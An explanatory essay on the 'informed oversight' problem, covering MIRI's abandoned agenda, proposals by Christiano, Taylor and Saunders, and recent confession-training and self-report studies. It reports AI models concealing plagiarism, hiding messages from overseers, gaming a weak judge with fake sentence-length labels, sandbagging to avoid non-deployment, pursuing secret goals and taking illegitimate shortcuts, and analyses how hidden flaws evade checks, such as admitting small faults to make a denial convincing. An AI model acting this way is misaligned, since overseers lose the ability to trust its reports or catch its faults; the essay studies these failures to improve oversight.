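The talk therefore opened with an agent smarter than its overseer, whereas the paper's discussion begins with a less intelligent one. That suited the talk, whose stated goal was to train smarter-than-human systems, but it meant using one name for two different problems. An honest list of sources would expose the plagiarist, but it wouldn't protect a person from a system that could persuade her to ignore it.

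An audience member also asked whether the report would have the same problems as the story, which is the natural objection to the proposal.

### How informed oversight differed from scalable oversight

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used "scalable oversight" for cases where the designer knows the right objective, or has some way of evaluating it, but finds it impractical to evaluate it often. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. The robot can ask people whether they have lost anything, but it can't keep interrupting them, so it has to learn the right behaviour from limited information.

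For Taylor and colleagues, informed oversight was about systems that are complex and potentially deceptive, even when feedback is easy to get. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 essays. In a pure case of scalable oversight, the overseer has time to read only 100 of them. Her 100 scores are correct, and the difficulty is getting good behaviour on the other 9,900. In a pure case of informed oversight, she reads all 10,000 carefully but still gives high scores to plagiarised ones. More time would solve the scalable oversight problem but not the informed oversight problem, because she would still reward plagiarism.

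The two cases overlap more than this suggests. With unlimited resources, the overseer could compare each essay with every book in the library, so plagiarism could be described as a flaw that just takes a lot of work to find. It is better to distinguish the cases by what the agent knows. The essay writer knows what it copied, whereas the cleaning robot doesn't know who owns the phone.

MIRI also treated the boundary between informed oversight and scalable oversight as loose. A chart in its announcement links the two with a symbol for similarities that are "sometimes very rough". Part of scalable oversight is recognising when the training data are too limited to determine the right reward. In the agenda itself, Taylor and colleagues put that part under a different topic, inductive ambiguity identification.

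The newer meaning of scalable oversight covers much of the informed oversight problem. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that could outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes in its definition the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. Neither definition has fully replaced the original, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the 2016 and 2022 definitions side by side. An essay writer can plagiarise without outperforming anyone, so the 2022 definition, read strictly, leaves out the case that Christiano and MIRI started from.

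### Who worked on the agenda, and who left

Taylor compiled the list of problems in 2016 after discussions with Christiano, Yudkowsky, MIRI's executive director Nate Soares and others. When MIRI first announced the work, it planned for half its team (Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) to spend most of their time on it. In its August strategy update, MIRI (2016) also named Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey. Soares expected modest progress that year but thought the programme was too new for anyone to predict breakthroughs.

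MIRI made less progress on the agenda than Soares expected. In April 2017, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* rated progress in five research areas from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Most of the agenda fell under two of them, error tolerance and value specification. Soares had predicted a 3 for each in 2016, and they got a 1 and a 2. The other three areas, which were part of MIRI's older and more mathematical research programme, met or beat his predictions. For 2017, he predicted a 1 for both error tolerance and value specification.

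LaVictoire and Taylor had left by July. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) linked a shift in the institute's research priorities to their departure and the arrival of four new researchers. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) adds that the researchers working on the agenda moved on to other projects "on good terms", and that this caused the year's largest deviation from planned spending.

### Why MIRI turned elsewhere

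MIRI gave its official reason in its review of 2017. It still called the agenda's problems highly important, but had found work on them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. It had also started new projects that relied more on programming and experiments. MIRI said excellent engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to these, whereas its earlier research had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

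Taylor gave a fuller account in a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS is the agenda's initials). She thought progress had been slow mainly because the problems were very difficult. She had chosen most of them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, without a strong intuition that progress was possible. Typically she had a flawed approach and a vague sense that a better one must exist, perhaps because people can do the task. This turned out to be a poor way to find tractable problems.

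She also preferred theory to experiments, and the problems didn't suit pure theory because they had no clear mathematical standard for a solution. She kept finding other work more worthwhile. In September 2016 she was working on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. She then turned to the disagreements between Christiano and Yudkowsky, and later to problems in the theory of induction and to strategy. She was officially the agenda's lead but "mostly did other things", and she regretted that this had made the official story somewhat misleading.

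Neither she nor MIRI gave a reason specific to informed oversight, so any more precise explanation is inference. Her complaint about missing mathematical standards fits this topic only partly. Her example is environmental goals, for which she wasn't sure a recognisable mathematical statement existed. For informed oversight she had already written one down: A's expected score for an output should equal the value A expects it to have. The work may well have stalled on the report, which had no such standard because nobody could specify a format that would expose unknown offences.

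The departures can't be the whole explanation, because Taylor had mostly turned to other subjects before she left. A loss of interest in the agenda's scenario is an even less likely cause. A 2016 comment on *MIRI update and fundraising case* describes that scenario as a pessimistic one, in which very capable AI arrives soon and is much like the deep learning of the time. By April 2017, MIRI's researchers on average thought the scenario more likely than before. This should have made the agenda look more valuable, so how tractable it seemed probably mattered more.

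MIRI's experience is weak evidence that informed oversight is intractable, however. Its researchers made little progress, but they also spent little time on it.

### Did MIRI publish anything further?

Taylor's statement links to four write-ups from her work on the agenda, all about inductive ambiguity identification, an approach she later suspected was a dead end. MIRI held a workshop on the agenda in 2017. By the end of that year, MIRI (2017) had moved most of the agenda into a category called robust delegation, which concerns how to hand a task to another agent and trust it to do it properly.

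In its review of 2017, MIRI gave robust delegation a 4 for progress, but that score doesn't measure progress on informed oversight. The results MIRI listed were on other subjects, such as how an agent can trust its successors, how measures fail when someone optimises for them, and how a system learns what people value. The 4 also doesn't show a recovery from the low scores for error tolerance and value specification, because the category's scores for 2015 and 2016 are the ones MIRI had earlier given to Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can reason about a more capable successor.

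MIRI may have done unpublished work on the problem, since it began withholding many of its results in early 2017. But Taylor's account makes a substantial hidden effort unlikely, at least while she led the agenda. An outside review, *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, also concluded from MIRI's publications that the 2016 turn towards machine learning was smaller in practice than it had first appeared. MIRI later cut back its alignment research more generally, and by December 2024 it was looking for communications specialists and technical governance researchers (MIRI, 2024).

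## Can the agent be trained to explain its own output?

An agent can be trained to explain its own output to some extent. Developers have trained language models to admit faults in their own work, and the admissions are often accurate. But the training gives an agent much less reason to admit a flaw that its overseer couldn't find alone and might not understand even when told. The main idea behind this training, rewarding the explanation separately from the work, was already in Christiano's 2016 post, which first describes three simpler approaches that fail.

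### Readable agents and separate explainers

Christiano first considered using only models whose computation the overseer, B, can read. Suppose the agent, A, writes essays with a short program that looks up three books on the topic, takes the best passages and swaps some words for synonyms. B is smarter than A and can follow every step, so B would see the copying without A having to explain anything.

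The most capable systems, however, are large neural networks rather than short programs. A network turns a topic into an essay through billions of multiplications, none of which is labeled "copying". B could print out every number and still not know that A had copied from a source. A program that B could read would write much worse essays. Researchers may learn to extract what B needs from a network's internals.

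The next attempt adds another agent, C, whose only job is to explain A's output to B. C's reward depends on how much its explanation helps B, so C gains nothing by hiding that A copied an essay.

But C has to find information that A already has. If C sees only the topic and the essay, it has to search the same million books as B. If C also sees a record of A's computation, that record contains the source, but C has to learn to interpret a network that it isn't part of, and to keep up as training changes that network. C probably has to be about as capable as A on every task A does before its explanations are very useful. A network may also be bad at describing its own computation, but it already contains the information.

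### One reward for the output and the report

So the third attempt has A write the report z itself. B reads the report before scoring the output y, and A's reward is

B + λ·Info,

where Info measures how much the report teaches B about y, and the number λ sets how much a good report is worth compared with a good essay. The obvious measure of Info is how far the report moves B's estimate of the essay's value. A false accusation would move it too, so B should pay only for what it can confirm, such as the title of a copied book.

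The table gives illustrative figures for three things A might do.

| What A does | B | Info | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original essay and reports fully | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Copies and conceals it | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Copies and discloses it | 0.2 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.10 |

The original essay scores a little below the concealed copy because A's own prose is clumsier. The report with the original earns almost nothing because B already assumed the essay was original, and no document could prove it. The disclosed copy gets a poor score from B but full marks for Info, since the report changes B's mind completely.

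Concealed plagiarism gets the highest reward when λ is below 0.7, and disclosed plagiarism does when λ is above 0.7. The original essay never gets the highest reward. At exactly 0.7, both kinds of plagiarism get 0.9 and the original essay gets 0.87.

Saunders describes the same two outcomes in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. When a good explanation would lower B's score, A will tend to take actions that it can explain well but that aren't good, or actions that look good and that it doesn't explain.

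The mixed reward can sometimes favor honest work. If B gave the original essay 0.85 instead of 0.8, honest work would earn the highest reward for any λ between 0.5 and about 0.72. In this example, the score must be above 0.83 for any such λ to exist. But a developer would need to know whether there is a workable range and where it lies, which depends on how well A's work with concealed flaws scores compared with its honest work. The developer can't measure that without already being able to find the flaws. The range would also vary from task to task and disappear on tasks where honest work is hard.

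### Separate objectives

The mixed reward gives A an incentive to hide what would hurt the essay's score, and another to write essays with something shocking to disclose. Christiano's remaining attempt removes both incentives by training the essay y only on B's score and the report z only on Info.

This works with the same figures, and nobody has to choose a λ. Suppose A has copied an essay. A's report earns 1 for disclosing the source and 0 for concealing it, so training pushes the report towards disclosure. B reads the report and gives the essay 0.2. An original essay would have got 0.8, so training pushes the essay towards originality.

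For an agent trained by policy gradient, a common form of reinforcement learning, a developer can do this by deleting terms from the update. Let π(y | x) be the probability that A writes essay y on topic x, and π(z | x, y) the probability that it then writes report z. After each attempt, ordinary training on the mixed reward moves the network's settings in the direction

(B + λ·Info) · [∇log π(y | x) + ∇log π(z | x, y)].

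Each ∇log π is the change in settings that would make the text A just wrote more likely. Multiplying out gives four terms, and the developer keeps two of them:

B·∇log π(y | x) + Info·∇log π(z | x, y).

One of the deleted terms multiplied B's score by the change that makes the report more likely, so it reinforced reports that made the essay look better. The other term reinforced essays that contained something for A to report.

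This is the best of the four ideas, but it has several weaknesses. One network usually writes both the essay and the report, so an update meant for the essay also changes how A writes reports. If training on essays gives the network a general habit of seeking B's approval, that habit can carry over to reports. The deletion also applies to a particular training rule. An agent that plans ahead and chooses its report by predicting the essay's score still has the incentive that the deletion was meant to remove.

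A subtler weakness remains even if the two objectives stay separate. A still chooses the essay for B's score, which now depends on how well A's report exposes the flaw. Suppose A knows a hundred ways to copy and can explain all but one so that B understands. An essay that uses that one still scores 0.9, which beats 0.8, so training on essays favours the kind of copying that the report fails to convey. This can happen even if A isn't trying to hide anything, since it may just be bad at explaining that method.

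Deleting the terms means A chooses its report as if the report couldn't affect the essay's score. Taylor and Olah formally define this kind of goal in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Their AI chooses a mix of actions that no other choice would beat if the probabilities of the channel's states were held fixed at the values that mix produces. In one example, the AI can make ten paperclips, which leads someone to press a shutdown button, or it can shut itself down. It earns 10 for making the paperclips if nobody has pressed the button and 10 for shutting down if somebody has. The best mix is to do each half the time, because both actions then have the same expected reward. Their examples are shutdown buttons and the code that computes an AI's reward, and they don't connect the definition to informed oversight. B's score could serve as the channel, but they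 warn that specifying any channel precisely will be difficult in practice.

### An overseer who remembers

Saunders keeps the combined reward and changes the overseer, B. It scores each essay before reading the accompanying report, but uses what it learned from all earlier reports. B rewards a report only for information that it couldn't have worked out from what it already knew.

The first time A copies an essay and discloses how, it gets 0.9 for the essay and full marks for the report, which is more than an original essay could earn. But B can now recognize the trick, so when A tries it again, B gives 0.2 for the essay and no reward for the report, which contains nothing new. A then does better by writing an original essay, which gets 0.8. Disclosure doesn't reduce A's reward in the round where it happens, and since each round is a separate episode, A gains nothing by saving a trick for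 later.

Under this scheme, A gets the most reward by finding a new way to misbehave and then admitting it, so B rewards a lot of bad work early in training. This is tolerable if the work does no harm and A eventually runs out of new ways to misbehave. Saunders expects A to become aligned "in some sense" in the limit, if A can eventually explain every deceptive strategy.

He adds three caveats. First, training becomes much harder, because A gets a high reward for each type of explanation only once, and the explanations may have to be better. Second, there may be a period when A can carry out a deceptive strategy but can't yet explain it well enough, during which A is not aligned and nobody can tell. Third, the scheme doesn't help with deceptive actions that have no generalizable explanation, meaning one that lets B recognise similar actions in future.

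That last caveat is probably the most serious. If A reports the title of the book it copied, B learns about only one book in a million, and A can copy a different one next time. To be very useful, the report has to describe how A picks its sources and how B could search for them. In the cat picture example, if A disclosed a message hidden in the lowest-order bits, B could scramble those bits from then on, but this wouldn't help with messages hidden elsewhere in the picture.

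### Confession training

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the closest modern counterpart to separate objectives. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it for a confession. In the confession, the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

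A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete the list is, how accurate the assessment is and how well it covers the uncertainties. This score trains only the confession and doesn't change the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps that reward and earns more by admitting that it cheated.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tried it on tests designed to provoke cheating, scheming, broken instructions and invented facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Read literally, that is a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of the time when it should have. Almost all the misses came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed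 its mistake. Informed oversight doesn't cover mistakes that A doesn't know about, so the 4.4% if anything overstates the failure for this problem.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. One task was to write a letter from a famous chef in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learnt to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length. The judge increasingly accepted the answers, but the confessions became more accurate during the same training, until the model admitted nearly every failure. For the chef's letter, it confessed that it had tried to alternate the lengths and failed.

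This is the most relevant result for informed oversight, because the judge couldn't see the flaw unaided and learned of it from the model's confession. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the result by arguing that honesty is the easiest way to earn reward for a confession. Suppose that on a hard programming task, the model has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so cheating has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a bluff might also work 50% of the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, the model earns more by confessing honestly.

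They also compared confessions before and after training, using a newer and somewhat improved training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, confessions after training were much more likely to name the broken instruction, while those before training more often expressed uncertainty. Training may have made the model more willing to admit faults, or it may just have made the model check its work more thoroughly. The tests provoke bad answers but weren't built to provoke lies in the confession, so they can't easily distinguish between these explanations.

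Results seemed to get worse on one test, which covers sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In this test, the model had read that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the trained model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues treat these as borderline cases, which is fair for scoring. But the motive matters most to an overseer, because wrong answers alone look like a lack of ability.

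Confession training has one clear advantage over the separate explainer C, because the network that writes the confession also wrote the answer and can draw on the internal states it had while writing it. Barak and colleagues don't yet know how much this helps. Because the network is shared, only the rewards are separate, and training the confession still changes the network that writes the answers, as in Christiano's version.

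The larger difference from Christiano's version is that the confession doesn't lower the answer's score. A copied essay still earns 0.9 and an original one 0.8, so training still favours copying and then confessing fully. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Developers can use the confessions to fix the scoring for later rounds, which gives them something close to Saunders's overseer who remembers.

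### Who judges the confession?

Barak and colleagues don't give their confession judge the correct answers, which lets them add confessions to any training task. The method is useful only if the judge can work without those answers, because a developer who already knew about every violation could penalise each one directly. But the judge then has to score a confession about work that it can't fully assess.

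Their defence is that an admission is easier to check than the whole answer, because the judge only has to look at the one thing the model says it did wrong. That is true of admissions, but to check a denial the judge has to search the whole answer for flaws, which it couldn't do in the first place.

A simple calculation gives the limits of the argument. Let q be the probability that the judge finds the flaw unaided, and p the probability that it understands and accepts an honest admission. A denial is rewarded with probability 1 − q and an admission with probability p, so honesty pays better only if

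p > 1 − q.

In the programming example, q is 0.5, so p has to exceed 0.5. Now take an agent that writes an economic forecast and picks its starting year to make a trend look stronger. Suppose, again for illustration, that the judge would notice the choice 2% of the time, and would follow an explanation of it and agree that it was a fault 90% of the time. Denying the fault then earns 0.98 on average, and admitting it earns 0.90. The better A hides a flaw, the closer p has to be to 1 for admitting the flaw to earn more than denying it.

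The cat picture is an extreme case where p is 1 and q is 0, because A can prove that it hid a message but B can never find one without A's help. Confession and denial earn the same reward, so training doesn't push A toward either.

Lying also probably isn't harder than telling the truth here. An elaborate cover story is hard to keep consistent, but A only needs to say "I followed every instruction." A can make its denial more convincing by admitting to a few small faults, because a judge that knows of no others will think the list is complete.

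A developer could give A a bonus for admitting to a serious flaw that the judge can confirm. In the forecast example, a bonus of 0.2 raises the average reward for an admission to 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, which is higher than 0.98. This is Christiano's Info reward again, which encouraged A to create things to disclose when one reward covered both texts. Keeping the rewards separate removes most of that danger, since the bonus never trains the answer directly. The bonus doesn't help with a flaw that the judge can't confirm even when A points it out.

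The rigid format also limits a confession to the questions its designers thought to ask. Barak and colleagues concede that a model might answer those honestly and never mention an offence that nobody asked about. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues raised the same worry about reports. Asking for every implicit objective is broader than asking for a list of sources, but it still relies on A to recognise the offence as one and on the judge to notice when A leaves it out.

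### Teaching honesty where the truth is known

If the judge can't see the flaws that matter, developers can train A to be honest about flaws the developers know of and hope that the honesty carries over to the hidden ones. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested this in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each in two short conversations, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In each conversation, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations.

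They gave the model long tasks with a second, secret goal and strict instructions not to reveal it. In one task it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, although those flights cost far more. In another it planned a day trip and secretly shared the user's location with an outside address. They then questioned the model about its goals.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. The fine-tuned model admitted it almost every time, and it admitted to a goal it didn't have in at most 1% of cases. Questioning's F1 score, which combines how many real cases a test catches with how often its alarms are right, rose from 0 to 0.98. The fine-tuned model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. This held on three of the four tasks even when the researchers gave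 the model an innocent cover story to use.

The training generalized surprisingly far beyond school questions. But the secret goal was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat something it had read. Li and colleagues note that the answers reflect what the model was told to do, whether or not it succeeded. In the plagiarism case, A's knowledge comes from its own work on the essay, and A may find it harder to put into words. The results also depended on how the questions were asked. The model denied the goal more often when the questioning opened with a free-form question instead of a multiple-choice one, and questions about harm worked less well than direct questions about a hidden goal.

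In a follow-up from spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that the training also makes the model get more facts wrong on questions like those in the training set. This is not surprising, since half of the training examples contain a false answer.

Other work tests self-reports outside these set-ups. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that give false answers on censored topics, so the researchers don't have to plant a lie. They ask each model whether its last response contained inaccuracies or left out key facts. Having a model classify its own answer as true or false worked well, which suggests that some of the relevant knowledge is available without special training. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to flag misconduct while they act, and far less of it went undetected.

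However, asking an agent for a report doesn't make it behave better. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine learning tasks that contain planted shortcuts. In one condition, the agents had to judge whether each experiment was valid and explain why as they logged it. They took illegitimate shortcuts in 40 of 71 runs with this requirement and in 35 of 63 without it, about 56% in both cases. Li and colleagues likewise found that their fine-tuned model pursued its secret goals as successfully as before.

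## Can rewards be designed so that hidden flaws do not pay?

In theory, developers can design such rewards for an agent that works out the best response to whatever reward it faces, but an agent that learns by trial and error may never notice that the reward discourages hidden flaws. Two early proposals tried to change the reward without relying on the agent (A) to explain its work. Jessica Taylor's proposal would reward A for varying its outputs, so that it couldn't keep submitting the few that fool the overseer (B). William Saunders's proposal would have B look for flaws at random and punish any it finds so heavily that even a tiny chance of detection deters A.

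### Rewarding variety

In Christiano's oracle model, an A that uses the back door submits only cheats, even though only about one in a thousand answers that pass B's test is a cheat. Taylor's proposal in *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* would make A's answer more like a random draw from all the answers that pass, and B's scores are nearly right for such a draw.

Under plain scoring, A can settle on any output that gets the top score. Taylor wanted a reward with only one best solution, so she scored A's whole distribution d, meaning the probability that A gives to each possible output y. The reward is

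F(d) = E_d[B(y)] − α·KL(d‖q).

The first term is A's average score. In the second, q is a reference distribution that the developer chooses. KL(d‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far d departs from q and is the average of log d(y) − log q(y) over A's outputs. α sets how large the penalty is for departing from q. RLHF commonly uses a divergence penalty of the same form, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains.

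The best distribution is

d*(y) = q(y)·exp(B(y)/α) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Rearranging the formula for d* gives B(y) = α·[log d*(y) − log q(y) + log Z]. Substituting this into the reward gives

F(d) = α·log Z − α·KL(d‖d*).

The first term doesn't depend on A. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so A gets the most reward exactly when d equals d*.

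A mostly imitates q when α is large and mostly maximizes B's score when α is small. Suppose q makes two essays equally likely, and B scores the first 0.9 and the second 0.8. At α = 1, A should write the first about 1.1 times as often as the second. The ratio is 2.7 at α = 0.1 and about 22,000 at α = 0.01. The penalty therefore doesn't reverse B's mistakes. If B scores a copied essay higher than an original one, A should still prefer the copy, only less strongly. The proposal helps most when good and bad outputs get the same score.

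The oracle model is such a case. For a given input, about 2^90 of the 100-bit answers pass B's test, and about 2^80 of those are cheats. If q makes all 100-bit strings equally likely, the best distribution gives every passing answer the same probability, because each scores 1. Roughly one passing answer in 1,024 is then a cheat. The proposal would reduce cheating from every answer to almost none, even though B still can't recognise cheats.

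### How much does a cheat lose?

An agent can earn nearly the maximum reward while behaving nothing like the best distribution. Taylor raised this worry herself, and the oracle model shows how it could happen.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Choosing evenly among 2^90 answers gives 90 bits of entropy. If A cheats by picking its back-door string at random, its answers are spread over about 2^80 possibilities, which gives about 80 bits. A loses only 10 bits even though it never does honest work, and this lowers its reward by about 7α, which is 0.35 if α is 0.05.

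A may also be unable to find the best distribution. Christiano objected that a bounded agent can't find the true optimum, so what matters is how it behaves when it optimises imperfectly. He suspected that in his model it might just cheat with a random back-door string. Suppose again that A can make 100 oracle queries per task, so honest search succeeds about 9% of the time. The table gives the total reward for searching honestly and for always cheating. The last row relates to a problem with measuring entropy, which is discussed later.

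| How the developer measures entropy | α | Honest search | Always cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Exactly | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.39 |
| With a model that can't recognise cheats | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

With exact measurement, cheating earns a higher reward than honest search when α is below about 0.067, and a lower one above that. So Christiano's suspicion is right for small values of α and wrong for somewhat larger ones. A suitable α exists here because cheats are a thousand times rarer than honest answers. A developer who didn't know how rare cheats were wouldn't know where to set α. Taylor similarly doubted whether one value could always be low enough to reward good work and high enough to single out one solution.

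### Measuring the entropy

Christiano thought the most fundamental difficulty was estimating the entropy during training. A developer has to judge from a sample how varied A's answers are. The obvious method is to train a second model to estimate the probability of each answer, and to reward A more for improbable ones.

But the second model, like B, can't find the back door. To anyone who can't, 80-bit cheats look just like a random sample of the 2^90 passing answers, so the model credits the cheating A with the full 90 bits and can't mark down the cheats without marking down good answers too. Cheating then earns 0.31 at α = 0.1, as in the last row of the table, and honest search earns 0.06.

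Taylor replied that A could generate its output one bit at a time, stating a probability for each bit before a random draw sets it. A sees each result before stating the next probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn bits gives the exact probability of the whole string, so nobody has to estimate it.

This works well in the oracle model. An honest A can choose the first 90 bits at random and search for a suitable last ten, but a cheating A can't, because the oracle fixes all 100 bits at once. With 100 queries, a cheating A could prepare 100 cheats and use the random draws to choose among them, but that gives it less than 7 bits of entropy instead of 80, so its loss is now far too large to overlook.

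Most valuable work is harder to produce this way. A writer who plans an essay before starting has settled many of the later words before writing the first. If the planning is hidden, an original essay can seem to have as little entropy as a copied one. Taylor conceded that generating strings bit by bit might be difficult, and suggested a more general method in which A builds its output from random coin flips and reversible steps, which a computer can undo. The developer can therefore trace an output back to its coin flips and calculate its probability.

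Christiano responded that a fully reversible computation lets anyone reconstruct everything A did from the output alone. Informed oversight is hard precisely when B can't do that, so the method might not address the hard cases. The alternative is to let A keep leftovers, such as notes it used but didn't submit. The developer can then calculate the probability of the output and leftovers together, but A could inflate its entropy without limit by adding random leftovers. Taylor proposed penalizing A for each bit of leftovers, so that adding random ones would gain it nothing.

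That charge fails on her own one-way function example, where a good output is O(111x) for some 128-bit string x. An honest A picks x at random, so its outputs have 128 bits of entropy. It has to keep x as a leftover, because nobody could recover x from the output. Since the output already determines x, keeping x adds no entropy, and the 128-bit charge for it brings A's measured entropy down to zero. An A that skips the work and submits 256 random bits has no leftovers and gets credit for all 256. Taylor agreed that the method wouldn't work for this example.

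### When flaws outnumber good work

Christiano's remaining objection applies even if A reaches the exact optimum and the developer measures entropy perfectly. Good plans may have to satisfy many constraints, while a plan with a subtle bug in one step may leave all the other steps free to vary.

Suppose a bridge has 1,000 sound designs, because every part has to fit the others, and a million designs with a weak joint that B can't see. If B gives them all the top score and q treats them alike, A would get the most reward by submitting weak designs about 999 times out of 1,000. An A that submitted only sound designs would get less reward because its designs varied less. Taylor's proposal would be worse here than plain scoring, which at least gives A no reason to add the weak designs.

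Taylor accepted the point. The developer would have to arrange the problem so that the single best distribution was also a desirable one. The natural way to do this is through the choice of the reference q, because the best distribution keeps q's proportions among outputs with the same score. If q is based on the work of careful engineers, few of its outputs may have weak joints. But it will do little about flaws that engineers often miss or that only an AI would think of, and a developer who could write down a q without such flaws would already know how to recognise them.

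### Rare checks and large penalties

Saunders accepts that B will usually miss a flaw, so his scheme, improbable oversight, sets a larger penalty for the flaws B does find. It follows a rule that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave for criminal law in 1789: the less certain a punishment is, the larger it has to be.

Let p be the chance that B catches a forbidden output, g the reward for one that B doesn't catch, and M the penalty for one that it does. The forbidden output is worth less than nothing to A if

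(1 − p)·g − p·M < 0.

With g = 1 and p = 0.001, the penalty has to exceed 999. A can always do nothing and get a reward of 0, so it should prefer that to any output it knows B forbids. If it can get a positive reward through honest work, it should do that instead.

In the plagiarism case, B compares the essay with a random thousand of the library's million books, which gives it a 0.001 chance of finding the source. B can do this even if every section of the essay looks perfect and B has no particular reason to suspect it. Any method with some chance of exposing the flaw is enough, even if that chance is small.

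The large penalty also makes B's false alarms more harmful. If B wrongly accuses an honest essay once in 10,000 times, a penalty of 999 reduces the average reward for honest essays by about 0.1, so an essay worth 0.8 earns 0.7 on average. If false alarms were as common as correct detections, the average reward for honest essays would be negative, and A would do best to stop writing. The scheme can therefore work even if B has a very low chance of detection, as long as its chance of a false alarm is much lower still.

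A smaller penalty would sometimes be enough. If a copied essay scores 0.9 and an original one 0.8, copying gains A only 0.1. A penalty of about 110 would then give original work the higher expected reward, and false alarms would reduce that reward by only 0.01 per essay on average. But to choose that figure, B would need to know how well A could do honestly. B doesn't need to know this to set Saunders's larger penalty, which only has to make forbidden work worse for A than doing nothing.

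Saunders makes two main assumptions. The first is that B can describe a set of possible clues that always includes at least one that would expose the flaw. For plagiarism, the set could be all selections of books from the library. The second assumption, which is harder to satisfy, is that A correctly understands how the penalty changes its expected reward.

### Penalties that never arrive

In the oracle model, B would guess an 80-bit string z at random and check whether it produces A's answer through the back door. The guess succeeds with probability 2^-80, so the penalty has to be about 10^24 for cheating to lower A's expected reward. But B would almost certainly never catch a cheat during training, so A's rewards and behaviour would be the same as without the penalty.

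A commenter made this objection to Saunders and put the danger point at a chance of about one in a billion. The trouble starts well before that. To estimate the average reward for an action within ε, an agent needs about

Var(R | a) / ε²

examples, where Var(R | a) is the variance of the reward R for taking action a. In the plagiarism case with a penalty of 999, the variance is also about 999. Learning the average reward for copying to within 0.1 takes about 100,000 copied essays, of which B catches only about 100. In the oracle model it takes more than 10^26 cheats.

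Saunders answered that a sufficiently intelligent A wouldn't need to experience the penalty. If it understood how B calculated rewards, it could work out that copying had a negative expected value. He was convinced of this but couldn't state it rigorously. The commenter replied that reinforcement learning agents acquire what they care about through training, so an enormous penalty has to appear in training to matter. The commenter's argument is stronger. Developers can easily tell a language model that a penalty exists, but the model won't necessarily act to avoid a penalty that has never affected its training.

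Saunders then suggested showing A prepared examples of plagiarism, each with the negative reward it would earn on average. That would remove the long wait, but A might learn only that B punishes the kinds of plagiarism in the examples. It might not apply this to a new way of hiding a message in a picture, and the developers couldn't prepare an example of a method they hadn't thought of.

His last suggestion was to build A to estimate separately how well B would score an output and whether a given clue would expose it. A could then combine the estimates by simulating many checks, and could ask B about particular clues before acting. This would let A learn from ordinary examples instead of relying on an extremely rare event. Saunders said he didn't yet have an exact specification, but thought he could test the idea in a toy model with the techniques then available.

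Saunders suggested that B could also improve its chance of catching A by using random locations in a record of A's memory as the clues. In the oracle model, a cheating A has to hold z in memory while it works. If z appears in 10 of 10 million locations and B reads a thousand locations at random, the chance of finding it rises from 2^-80 to about 0.001, and a penalty of 999 is enough again. The commenter pointed out that B would then have to understand what it was reading, which brings back much of the original difficulty. Still, a one in a thousand chance of recognising plagiarism in A's memory is easier to achieve than a 90% chance.

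Saunders also considered using every possible text up to some length as clues, reasoning that one of them must describe A's deception. Most would be gibberish, which B could ignore. But some might persuade B that good work was forbidden, and with penalties this large, a few such texts could be ruinous for an honest A.

### An agent that isn't sure it is innocent

So far we have assumed that A knows whether it copied. But an honest A can't always be sure that its essay is original, and Saunders found that the basic scheme gives an uncertain A the wrong incentives.

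Suppose A can write an essay about Shakespeare that would score 0.9 or one about an obscure blog post that would score 0.6. Because so many people have written about Shakespeare, the first essay has a 5% chance of accidentally resembling ten existing books. The second has a 1% chance of resembling one. B catches a resemblance to ten books with probability 0.01 and a resemblance to one with probability 0.001. If the penalty is 1,000, A expects to lose 0.5 on the Shakespeare essay and 0.01 on the other, which leaves expected rewards of 0.4 and 0.59. A therefore writes about the blog post, even though the Shakespeare essay would be better.

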